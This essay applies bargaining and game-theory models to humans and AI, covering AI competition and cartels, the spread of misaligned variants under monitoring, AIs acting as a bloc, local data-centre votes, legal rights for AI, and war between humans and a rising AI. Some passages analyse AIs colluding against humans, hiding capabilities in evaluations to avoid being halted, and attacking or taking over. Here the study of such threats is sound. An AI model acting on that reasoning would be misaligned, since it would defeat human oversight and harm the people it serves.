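When θ is 0.9, the bidding stops at a share of 0.1 with any number of bidders from two up. This is the same limit as before, the most that a single AI would have given up for human help, but competition ensures that humans get all of it.

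Competition among AIs can help humans a lot or very little. In the earlier case, AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, and humans would lose half of what they had before AI if bargaining broke down. A single AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them with a payoff of about 0.32. If θ is 0.5, competing AIs would raise this to 0.92, well above the 0.63 that humans had before AI. If θ is 0.9, competition raises it only to 0.39. AIs bid for what humans supply only while they need it, just as taxi firms would stop bidding for drivers once cars drove themselves.

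The AIs would gain by agreeing not to outbid one another, and the same figures show how much. At θ = 0.5, such a cartel could cut the human share from 0.5 to less than 0.08 and divide the rest among its members. At θ = 0.9, it could only cut the share from 0.1 to the same level. A cartel would therefore do the most harm while AI still needed people badly, which is also when people would be best placed to punish it, if they noticed.

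Competition among sellers, by contrast, helps people who buy AI services even when they have nothing to offer except money. Hegseth, for example, could dismiss Anthropic's objections because other developers were willing to sell him something similar. Such competition could keep helping people after their work had lost its value, but only if they still had their money and the law still protected it.

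### Which variants spread

When there are many AIs, some will also become more common than others, because developers copy and modify the models that do well and retire the rest. Mohseni asks what happens if variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant, one that cares about humans, leaves them a share of the resources. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but it risks a penalty if caught, such as its developer shutting it down or customers abandoning it.

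Suppose the aligned variant leaves humans 0.2 and keeps 0.8. Monitors catch the misaligned variant 30% of the time and take half of what it has, so it keeps 0.85 on average. If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, the misaligned one grows faster and, starting from 1% of the population, makes up more than half after 76 rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI changing its mind about humans.

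If monitors caught the misaligned variant half the time, the expected penalty would be 0.25 and the variant would die out. The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give up, so an expected penalty of 0.15 would be enough to protect a share of 0.1. Uncomfortably for humans, this means that the more generous the aligned AIs are, the better the policing has to be.

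Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they watch, because when AIs watch other AIs from the same population, some of the monitors will be misaligned too. He assumes that misaligned monitors catch nothing, so the expected penalty shrinks as misalignment spreads. It starts at 0.25 and falls below 0.2 once more than a fifth of the population is misaligned. The misaligned variants die out if their share is below a fifth and take over if it is above.

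One very well aligned AI wouldn't be enough to make up for the others. Any AI that cares about humans wants them provided for, but would rather another AI did it. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The generous ones therefore spend their resources on humans and stop growing, while the others expand. If even one AI with some resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to or below the level people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

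These results assume that keeping more resources means spreading more, which today is true only indirectly. Models don't keep resources. Developers decide which models to run, and as Mohseni acknowledges, this is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder can select for gentleness if buyers want gentle animals, but buyers may want something else. For example, the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic because the company insisted on more restrictions than its rivals, including protections for other people that it refused to drop.

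### Would AIs bargain as a bloc?

If the AIs act together, the benefits of competition disappear, and so does the safety that Assadi hopes to get from many AIs fearing one another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. To act as a bloc, AIs would have to collude while avoiding both coordination failures and conflict. They would also need binding deals, which Assadi expects AIs to make only imperfectly.

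The 2026 hold-up experiment on renegotiable options is some evidence against automatic solidarity among AIs. The AI agents never invested, so they passed up a gain they could have shared.

That is better evidence about AIs working for different people than about AIs with a common cause. The agents played in pairs and had nothing to gain at the expense of humans. They behaved like two companies that won't trust each other over a contract, but such companies may still lobby together against a tax. There was little evidence on larger groups when Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, because developers were testing their systems in isolation.

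Copies of one model are the most likely to form a bloc. Mohseni notes that they may bargain as one party, as may different AIs run by one developer. Two copies facing the same choice will tend to choose alike, so they may not need to communicate. When a soldier refuses an order, an officer can usually find another who will obey. If a copy of a model refuses a task because of its training, the next copy will probably refuse too, and the customer has to find another developer. The Pentagon could do that, but a country that ran nearly everything on one model could not.

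Copies of a model that share weights don't necessarily share an aim. Suppose one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. If each wants to serve its own client, they are opponents, and being identical doesn't help either of them. If both want some state of the world, such as more computing power for models like themselves, they share an aim, and their clients may be paying for a negotiation that is partly for show. Whether copies share an aim therefore largely depends on whether training gives a model aims that change with its user or aims that stay the same whoever the user is.

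Present models seem both to serve different users and to share values. Claude works for whoever is using it, but the D.C. Circuit cites Anthropic's account of training it to respect values such as privacy and political freedom, and every copy has those values. These shared values may well be good for humans, but they mean that millions of copies could take the same side in a dispute without anyone organising them.

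### Alliances between humans and AIs

The sides might not divide into humans and AIs. Rival developers and governments own the machines that AI runs on, and each trains or buys systems to pursue its own ends. Hammond and colleagues point out that AIs perfectly aligned with different people can still end up in conflict if those people's interests conflict. Some humans and their AIs would then likely ally against other humans and their AIs, and the owners who profit from an AI would usually be on its side.

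Even the Pentagon case didn't divide people neatly by employer. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, and so did a group of retired senior officers.

Humans could be valuable as allies, whatever their work is worth. Suppose two rival AIs each control 45% of the resources that would decide a conflict between them, such as energy, computing and weapons, and humans control the other 10%. Any two of the three can together defeat the third. Humans are then as useful an ally as either AI, much as a small party can decide who governs when no large party has a majority. The Shapley value, a standard measure of power in such situations, assigns each of the three a third of the power.

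This could hold even at θ = 1, when human labour is worthless to AI. It doesn't contradict Mohseni's limit on what competing AIs will pay, because that limit applies to help with production and this is help in a fight. In his terms, such help falls under γ, the cost that humans can impose on AI, though here they impose it by joining the other side.

This leverage is precarious, though. If one AI grows from 45% to 51%, it can win alone and nobody needs the humans any more. If the two AIs are copies of one model and act as one, humans face a single opponent with 90%. The example also treats humans as a single party with 10% to offer, but an AI looking for allies would need only the few people who control the power stations or weapons it lacks.

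For the next several years, such mixed alliances look more likely than a bloc of AIs. AI systems run on computers owned by companies and states that compete fiercely, and they mostly work for particular clients. That could change if one developer's model came to do most of the world's work, or if models began to carry aims from one user to the next.

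## Humans do not hold their leverage together

When the Chilean government negotiated with a copper company, it spoke for the whole country, so the company couldn't get around a refusal by making an offer elsewhere in Chile. No government represents all of humanity, so an AI company that one town or country turns away can try another, and an AI acting for itself could do the same. Most of the bargains discussed so far treat humans as a single party. People who bargain separately may get much less, even while AI can't do without them.

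### Three towns and one buyer

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a case in which several identical groups of people could each supply all of an input that AI needs. Each group names its terms, and AI buys from whichever asks least. Mohseni proves that every group then ends up with only what it would have had without an agreement, however much AI needs the input. If the winning group were getting more, a losing group could ask for slightly less and win instead.

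In an invented example, a company wants to build one data centre on a site that is worth 10 to it. Three towns could provide a site, and each would lose 1 in land, water and quiet by doing so. If the first town asks for 6, the second can ask for 5, and the bidding continues until the price is 1, which just covers the town's loss. The company keeps 9. If the site were worth 1,000, the price would still be 1. A town that would lose less than the others does slightly better. If the towns would lose 1, 2 and 4, the town that would lose 1 can charge almost 2 before the next one undercuts it.

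Suppose the three identical towns agree to negotiate only as a group. The company gets nothing without a deal with them, so the Nash rule splits the gain of 9 equally between the company and the group, and the company pays 5.5. The town with the data centre takes 1 to cover its loss, and the three towns share the other 4.5, or 1.5 each.

The company can break this agreement by offering one town 3. That town would gain 2 instead of 1.5, and the company would save 2.5. The other two towns would get nothing. So a joint refusal works only if the towns can stop one another from accepting such an offer.

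Separate bans don't produce the same result. If two of the towns ban data centres, the company has to deal with the third, which can charge 5.5 and keep the whole gain of 4.5. The other two towns avoid a loss, but the third gains the bargaining power they gave up.

The price also depends on how many buyers there are and how many sites each one needs. If four companies each wanted a site and only these three towns had one, the companies would bid the price up towards 10. If a single company needed all three towns, any one of them could stop the project. The company and the three towns would have a gain of 7 to divide, and an equal split among the four would give each town 1.75, even if the towns had no agreement with each other.

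### Who is hard to replace

Chip-making looks most like the case where the buyer needs everyone. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay about countries with no leading AI developer, points to the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits, South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's chips. These are chokepoints, inputs that AI needs and can get from only one supplier or one coordinated group. While that remains true, their suppliers needn't fear being undercut. Leicht warns that such positions don't last, because equipment becomes obsolete and rivals find ways around a bottleneck.

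The owners of chips and data centres are less secure, because a developer can rent computing from several companies. For now, demand for computing exceeds supply, which gives these owners bargaining power over developers. That power will fall if the shortage ends. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies could spend $650 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. Many of the owners also develop AI or hold shares in companies that do, so they have little reason to use their bargaining power for people who do neither.

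The American government has more power over AI than most other governments because it has jurisdiction over the leading American developers. It can tax them, take them over or restrict what they sell. It used the last of these powers in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. American voters can influence how it uses these powers. Leicht counts 193 countries that have no leading developer to tax or regulate, and whose citizens cannot vote in the country that does.

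These countries may also get the best models late. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group early access to its Mythos model. Leicht reports that the first list included no companies or governments outside the United States, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend the list. By late May, a handful of American firms had used the model for two months before anyone else. A two-month delay matters little for writing letters, but it could matter a good deal in computer security or financial trading, where success depends on having a better model than one's rivals.

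Leicht thinks these countries could gradually lose any say over the countries that use advanced AI well. He doesn't expect them to become poor, and they could keep growing at ordinary rates, with healthier people and more leisure. He says his forecast assumes, among other things, that AI progress continues and that American developers capture most of the gains. The forecast would be much less worrying if other countries could always use a free model a few months behind the best. Leicht doubts that they can count on this, because the cost of keeping up is rising and Chinese companies seem to be moving away from publishing their models.

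Leicht would prefer a country in this position to offer land, electricity, money or political tolerance for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models they run. He argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power its companies had already paid for. The country may be tempted to protect a domestic AI industry from American competition instead, but Leicht thinks this would leave it with second-rate AI that nobody else wants, after it had neglected things that others would pay for.

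But many countries can offer land and electricity. If twenty of them did so, they would bid against one another like the three towns, and might end up with ordinary customer contracts instead of guaranteed access. His advice is stronger for countries with something scarcer, such as Germany's and Japan's manufacturing skills or a military base that Washington wants to keep.

Some competing sites have become less attractive for other reasons. The Gulf states offered cheap energy, plentiful capital and light regulation, but in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026). Countries that can promise safety now have fewer rivals.

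Most workers are easy to replace with other workers, so they have little leverage as individuals even where AI needs human labour. Software engineers in Silicon Valley were an exception for years, and companies competed for them with high salaries, free meals and laundry. Other workers have had to act together. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites the economists Acemoglu and Johnson, who found that new technology raises wages only under some conditions, including workers' ability to bargain collectively and strike. Carvalho adds that industrial countries built welfare states to head off the threat of revolution. He also expects AI companies could one day put similar pressure on a whole country by cutting off the AI services its economy depends on.

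### What the data-centre votes changed

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states. They chose a restriction or ban in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Many of the voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

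These votes show that local people can still stop construction on their own land, but it is less clear that they can stop it altogether. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the investment would go to communities that had not shut themselves off. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) follows several projects and finds that this is already happening.

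In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May against advancing a proposed data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved one on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. In Louisiana, Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a campus in Richland Parish, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. The state rewrote its zoning rules and created a sales tax exemption to attract the project.

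Richland Parish did not necessarily make a mistake, since a poor place can reasonably accept a project that a richer one refuses. But the towns example also predicts this choice, because a company that faces more refusals can still build wherever people need the money most.

Tran cites a Data Center Watch count that found local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, two-thirds of the projects the group was tracking that quarter. The count combines blocked projects with delayed ones and doesn't show how many developers built somewhere else. It is good evidence that refusal delays developers, but weak evidence that refusal reduces how much they build overall.

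States and cities have long outbid one another for foreign factories in much the same way. In *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE-state bargaining*, Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024) explain that a company has many alternatives if it needs only generic land, labour or infrastructure, and few if it needs something rare. They compare the carmaker Daimler's entry into two of its largest markets, the United States and China. In the United States, Daimler negotiated a fairly standard exchange of jobs for subsidies and kept full ownership. China required it to work with local partners and help build up local suppliers.

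Bhaumik and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two governments wanted. It may also be partly because one government controlled access to China's whole market, whereas an American state that wants a car factory has 49 possible rivals.

Companies used to have an easy time negotiating over data centres. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) describes hurried and often secret negotiations that set communities against one another. Secrecy makes this worse, because a town that doesn't know what its neighbour was offered can't tell whether its own offer is good. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents learned of a planned Microsoft data centre only after officials had been discussing it for more than a year.

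That balance has begun to change, because developers now compete for the few very large sites with good power connections. Goetzel and colleagues think this gives communities a little leverage, which they could use to ask for computing time for local universities or a share of the project's profits. Martin (2026) writes in *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* that developers in Texas have started asking communities for permission, which they had rarely needed to do before.

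A community that bans data centres doesn't use this leverage to get better terms. Voters who want no data centre on any terms won't mind. But one Wisconsin community left more room to bargain with a rule that will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. A developer can then try to offer terms that a majority will accept.

### Why the holders of leverage may keep the gains

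Even a group that controls a real chokepoint may use it only for its own benefit. Mohseni considers a case in which a small elite, 5% of the population, controls what AI depends on and everyone else controls none of it. He calculates how aligned AI would have to be for each group to stay better off than before AI. Alignment here is the weight, from 0 to 1, that AI gives to people's welfare rather than its own goal.

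| AI's independence θ | Alignment the elite needs | Alignment everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The elite stays above its old position without any care from AI until θ passes 0.92. To do the same, everyone else would need AI to care a great deal about them even when it could produce only half its output alone. The exact numbers depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two sides' payoffs, so the contrast between the columns matters more than the figure 0.81.

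The contrast arises because he assumes that the rest of the population has less than half the elite's bargaining power and that a breakdown is four times as harmful to them. With the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5 either. So the calculation shows how badly most people could do if they are easy to replace and have more to lose from a breakdown, but it doesn't prove that they will lose out early. Those conditions are plausible for people who can't withhold anything scarce.

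It also means an average can hide the problem. If the elite gains enough, humans could be better off on average than before AI even though most people are worse off.

Drago and Laine explain in *The Intelligence Curse* why a government or company that profited from AI might not share the gains. They start from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port, so it gains little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale, because oil, unlike AI, runs out and still needs some workers.

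They reply to people who expect some jobs, such as teaching, to remain human because parents prefer it. Parents may well want a human teacher, but the state has less reason to pay for the school if the children will never earn anything it can tax.

The evidence for a resource curse in oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

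Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine worry that a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have less to fear. They place more hope in Norway's example, where the oil fund holds more than $300,000 for every citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and few countries could quickly develop both.

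If Drago and Laine are right, countries with strong democratic institutions should secure a public share of AI's income before it becomes large. They also suggest watching where a government's money comes from as a warning sign. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a government depended on AI companies as heavily as those two depend on oil, it would have less reason to care whether anyone else could earn a living.

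Scholars of foreign investment have met the same problem. Bhaumik and colleagues complain that their field mostly treated the host state as a single party that wanted economic benefits. In their model, a government values an outcome at

U = a × (citizens' welfare) + (1 − a) × (private benefits to the elite)

where a is 1 in a perfect democracy and 0 in a perfect autocracy. Real governments are in between. Suppose one AI company offers a country a deal worth 10 to its citizens and nothing to its rulers, while another offers 2 to the citizens and 6 to the rulers. The government values the first deal at 10a and the second at 2a + 6(1 − a). It picks the second if a is below about 0.43, even though the citizens lose 8.

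A government like that could bargain well with the AI company and still leave its people with little, because more bargaining power for the host would mostly enrich the elite. Bhaumik and colleagues leave out differences between regions of the same country, so their model helps explain divided interests within a government but not towns that undercut one another.

### Different people in different roles

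All this makes it hard to give humans one role in Vernon's model. Someone who can block the supply of chips has a very different bargaining position from someone whose job an AI has learned to do.

| Group | Closest role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Government of a country with a chokepoint in chip-making | Host with something scarce | A second supplier in another country |
| Government of a country with a leading AI developer | Host to that developer | Its own dependence on the developer's models |
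| Government with neither | Host with many rivals | A scarce skill or resource of its own |
| Town deciding on a data centre | Host before the investor enters | An agreement with other towns |
| Town with a finished data centre | Host after the investor has sunk its money | A state law that overrides the town's powers |
| Worker whose job AI has learned | Investor whose contribution is sunk | New work that AI can't yet do |
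| Shareholder in an AI company | Partner of the other side | Dilution, or AI that stops serving its owners |

A town with a finished data centre is in the position of Vernon's host state, because the building can't leave. Several American governors have already become less generous. Tran reports that Illinois's J.B. Pritzker and Maryland's Wes Moore used to court the industry with tax breaks and easier permits, but later moved towards new environmental guidelines and a halt to tax incentives. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). But these bargains are with companies, and a higher tax on a building doesn't make AI any more dependent on people.

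One household can have several of these roles. A retired teacher in Ohio might vote against a data centre, own shares in its developer through a pension fund, and have a son who lost his bookkeeping job to a model. She would gain financially from the construction she opposes. Her son can't expect much help from the fund, because its managers are supposed to maximise its returns.

### Institutions that pool leverage

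People have often found ways to stop undercutting one another. A trade union does this for workers, and a national government can do it for towns. In Mohseni's account, a coalition that jointly controls an input counts as a chokepoint and can keep its members better off than they were before.

Ruddock reports that voters in ten Ohio cities and villages recently passed charter changes to restrict very large data centres, several with at least 70% of the vote. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan volunteer group, supported all ten. The changes made it harder for a developer to pressure one place by threatening to build in a neighbouring one.

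Ten places are still too few to form a chokepoint, since Ohio alone has more than 200 data centres and a developer can build in another town. States can do more. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in construction. Kump cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that about 40% of planned US data-centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. Other states would struggle to absorb that much quickly. But the pauses are still only promises, and the new governor of Texas doesn't take office until January 19.

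Opposition to data centres has already won better terms for people who never voted on one. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a non-binding compact with the White House, promising to pay for the power plants and transmission lines their data centres need. Microsoft has said it will stop accepting local tax breaks, and OpenAI's new terms rule out secret deals with local officials. These concessions are worth having, but none of them gives the public a share of what AI produces.

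A higher level of government can also take leverage away from a lower one. In 2025, West Virginia's Senate voted 32 to 1 for a law that exempts certified data centres from city and county rules, including those on zoning and noise. A town there could do very little to keep such a project out, even if it copied Ohio's ballot measures. The state now holds the leverage its towns had and has chosen to use it to attract data centres.

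## Which side cannot make a credible promise

In Vernon's model, the host's promise is the one that fails, because the company has to build the mine before it collects its profits. So another way to identify the host is to ask which side the other has to trust. For humans and AI, the answer may change over time. An AI that works for a promised reward has to trust humans while they control the law, but humans will have to trust AI if it later becomes the stronger side.

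### An AI that works before it is paid

Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for a thousand hours of computing time to use as it likes. Once people have the formula, the AI can't take it back, just as a company can't take a mine home. Under present law, people could then refuse to provide the computing time, or the AI's owner could keep it. An AI that expected this would have no reason to do the work, apart from any its training had given it.

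Salib and Goldstein worry that humans and AI might attack each other, which would be worse than a missing vaccine. In their model, humans and an AI with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans can attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

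| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

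One possible fix is to give the AI a right not to be switched off while still making it work mostly for humans. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave humans with 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

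The right is also hard to believe in, because humans could otherwise take everything it gives the AI. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A court can enforce a single sale, such as the sale of a vaccine, even though it can't enforce peace between humans and AI. In their example, each side gains 3 if both honour the trade but only 2 if either cheats and the dispute goes to court, so both deliver.

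A successful attack gains 5,000 once, while trade can continue and earns each side 3 every time. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

This calculation counts a gain in ten years the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only mean that more trades are needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to no more than 5,000. With one trade a day, peace wins only if the two sides discount the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year.

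The same arithmetic applies to the risk that trade will stop. If there is a one in a thousand chance each day that one side will no longer need the other, the expected value of trading is only 3,000, and attacking looks better again. The payoffs are invented, so these limits aren't estimates, but they show that the argument holds only if both sides expect to keep trading.

Even then, trade doesn't make peace certain. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to give AI systems these rights early, while humans could still take all the value of their work. Giving up that value would be better evidence of human intentions than a promise alone. The American states that have denied AI legal personhood are sending the opposite signal.

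In their article, Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and could defeat them quickly and without risk, before people could destroy what the AIs wanted to capture. Legal rights would not change what such an AI did. They think an AI would have to be extremely capable to reach that point, and that humans might have something worth buying long after AI was better than them at every task.

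### Whether humans would keep their word

One objection is that humans would still write the law, so they could give AI systems property one year and tax it all away the next. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments already have this power over foreign companies and immigrants, who mostly can't vote, but few tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless. A government that did would lose the business that made the rights worth granting.

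This reply holds as long as whoever confiscates the property also bears the loss. A footnote in the same article describes a case where others bore it. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants whose families had converted from Judaism, and used the money to look for more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The country's trade suffered, but the Inquisition kept the assets, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it. Since humans don't act as one party either, a government that needed money could seize AI property and leave everyone else to bear the loss of trade.

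Humans would also be more tempted to seize an AI's savings as those savings grew. In the model, the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. But an AI that saved all its earnings would have 30,000 after 10,000 trades, while the next 1,667 trades would still be worth only 5,001 to humans. An AI could protect itself by spending its pay as it earned it, leaving little to seize. But it would then have little to lose by breaking the law, and one reason for giving it property was to give it something to lose.

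Salib and Goldstein weaken the promise further when they reassure people who fear granting rights too soon. They say that if some AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against AI, and AIs' legal rights would be unlikely to stop them. That seems right, but it means a law-abiding AI would have to worry about losing everything because of what another AI had done.

Humans' promise to AI is only partly credible. They have a reason to keep it while they gain from trade with AI and expect to keep gaining, much as a host state has a reason to honor its terms with a mining company while it wants the company to open another mine. The AI is the investor, and its sunk investment is the work it has already delivered.

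### When AI becomes the stronger side

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Salib's co-author Goldstein, starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

Such a deal can still fail if one side is getting stronger. Suppose there is 100 to divide every year for ten years. A war now would leave humans with an expected 40 a year, or 400 in total. If humans keep the peace, the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. Humans could then expect only 8 a year from a war, so the AI would need to give them only slightly more than that. Even if it handed over all 100 in the first year, humans would end up with about 172. Humans therefore do better by fighting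 now, even though an even split for all ten years would have given each side 500.

The AI could sincerely promise the even split, but in year two it would have no reason to keep that promise. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a more powerful opponent.

Slow changes in power are less dangerous, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. Goldstein expects AI's power to change quickly. He points out that models have sometimes gained abilities suddenly as developers trained them on more data, and that AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems.

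Some of the most important deals would change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker, and it may then doubt that humans will keep to the rest of the bargain. Letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans instead. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power somewhat.

### Halting something that could have helped everyone

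Short of war, humans can stop developing more capable AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models this choice in two periods. In the first, humans and AI reach an agreement. Humans can then halt development and keep those terms, or let AI become more capable and independent and renegotiate later.

In an invented example, humans now get 6 and AI gets 4. If development continues, the total rises from 10 to 30, but AI becomes strong enough to leave humans only 3.

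| | Humans | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans halt development | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Development continues with no binding promise | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Development continues and AI must give humans 8 | 8 | 22 | 30 |

Humans halt because 6 is better than 3, so the extra 20 is never produced. If the AI could bind itself to give them 8, humans would let development continue and both would be better off. The same is true of any amount between 6 and 26. Humans could reasonably ask for more than 8, since an equal split of the extra 20 would give them 16. But they can ask for it only while they are able to halt, because after that they get 3.

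Humans wouldn't need to be certain that the AI would keep its word. Say the AI promises them 8, and they would get only 3 if it broke the promise. Continuing is then better than halting if they think the promise has more than a 60% chance of holding. With a promise of 18, the chance would only need to exceed 20%. But the AI would save 15 by breaking the larger promise and only 5 by breaking the smaller one, so a more generous promise is also harder to believe.

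In Mohseni's model, a binding promise from the AI would prevent every halt that left both sides worse off. Enough alignment would do the same, because an AI that cared about people would leave them more than 6 even without a promise.

Humans also have to know how capable the AI is. In the example, an AI that gets through the decision point without a binding promise gains 23, the difference between 27 and 4. If people plan to halt any system that does very well in tests, the AI has a strong reason to do badly. Even if evaluators caught half of such attempts, hiding its ability would be worth 11.5 on average. Mohseni adds that an aligned AI might also hide its ability if it valued being allowed to continue, so catching a model doing so wouldn't prove that it meant harm. A binding promise would remove the motive, because humans would no longer want to halt a capable system.

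Both sides' promises can be doubtful at once. People who expect a payoff of only 3 later have more reason to break their promises to AI now, and an AI that expects them to do so has less reason to wait before breaking its own. Salib and Goldstein would try to slow the shift in power by forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much power an AI could have gained by breaking the rule, even if it had done no harm yet. The rule could keep trade going longer, provided humans could still collect the penalty.

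### Kennecott and Anaconda

Some investors have protected themselves better than others against hosts they couldn't trust. In Chile, Kennecott had allies and got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies inside the country and had received nothing by the time of Theodore Moran's 1973 study, which Eden and colleagues cite.

The comparison covers only two companies, but it is more useful than most because they were in the same industry and dealt with the same country. Moran concluded that a mining company should put less of its own money at risk and give the host more to lose by turning on it. Kennecott's allies served the second purpose, because Chile couldn't take the mine without also quarrelling with them.

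Foreign oil companies used outside help in Canada too. According to a 1986 study that Eden and colleagues cite, they defeated the government's National Energy Program by getting the US government on their side, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

In both cases, the companies had an ally that the host still had to deal with. Humans can find such allies today, since AI companies depend on banks, customers and several governments. But if AI no longer needed anything from people, more human allies would add only their ability to do damage, so humans would need allies among the AIs.

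One way to make an AI's promise to pay humans credible would be to mix human claims with AI claims. If people and AI systems held the same bonds and shares, with nothing to show which belonged to whom, an AI could not default on humans without also defaulting on other AIs. This would build Assadi's argument for AI property into the financial system. It would have to be in place early, and it would fail if AIs found a way to tell the owners apart.

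### Handing things over in stages

A company can also hold something back, as manufacturers do when they keep a host waiting for the next technology. Eden and colleagues cite a study of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985, which found that those with more advanced technology were better at keeping the terms they had negotiated over the long run.

Humans already supply electricity and new chips a little at a time. If people signed over a thousand power stations in return for a promise, they would have little left to withhold, whereas selling the electricity by the month would risk only a month's payment.

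But as with a series of mines, this works only if neither side knows which delivery will be the last. Suppose people plan to deliver ten batches of chips, and the AI gains 3 from each batch it pays for. If it takes a batch without paying, it gains an extra 12 but gets no more chips. Cheating on the first batch would lose it nine later gains worth 27, so it pays. Cheating on the seventh would lose it only 9, so it cheats. People who foresee this will stop after the sixth batch. But then the AI would cheat on the sixth because it is the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier batch, back to the first.

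Salib and Goldstein accept that their model depends on a series of trades with no fixed end. AI's growing independence could give the series an end date. If everybody can see that AI will run its own chip factories in five years, people know when it will no longer need to pay them, and the deal may start to fail well before then.

### Keeping something out of reach

Some companies spread production over several countries, so that no single host can seize a working business. For humans, the equivalent would be something AI needs and can't copy or capture. A chip factory is a better candidate than a model's weights, because it is large, fragile and hard to replace, while anyone who gets hold of the weights can copy them.

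Salib and Goldstein suggest going further, with a system that would automatically cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if AI seized power. They compare it to a retreating army burning its own crops, except that burning crops starves the army's own people, whereas people could manage without the newest AI chips much more easily than AI could, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. Even a fair chance that the system would work might be enough to make an attack a bad bet.

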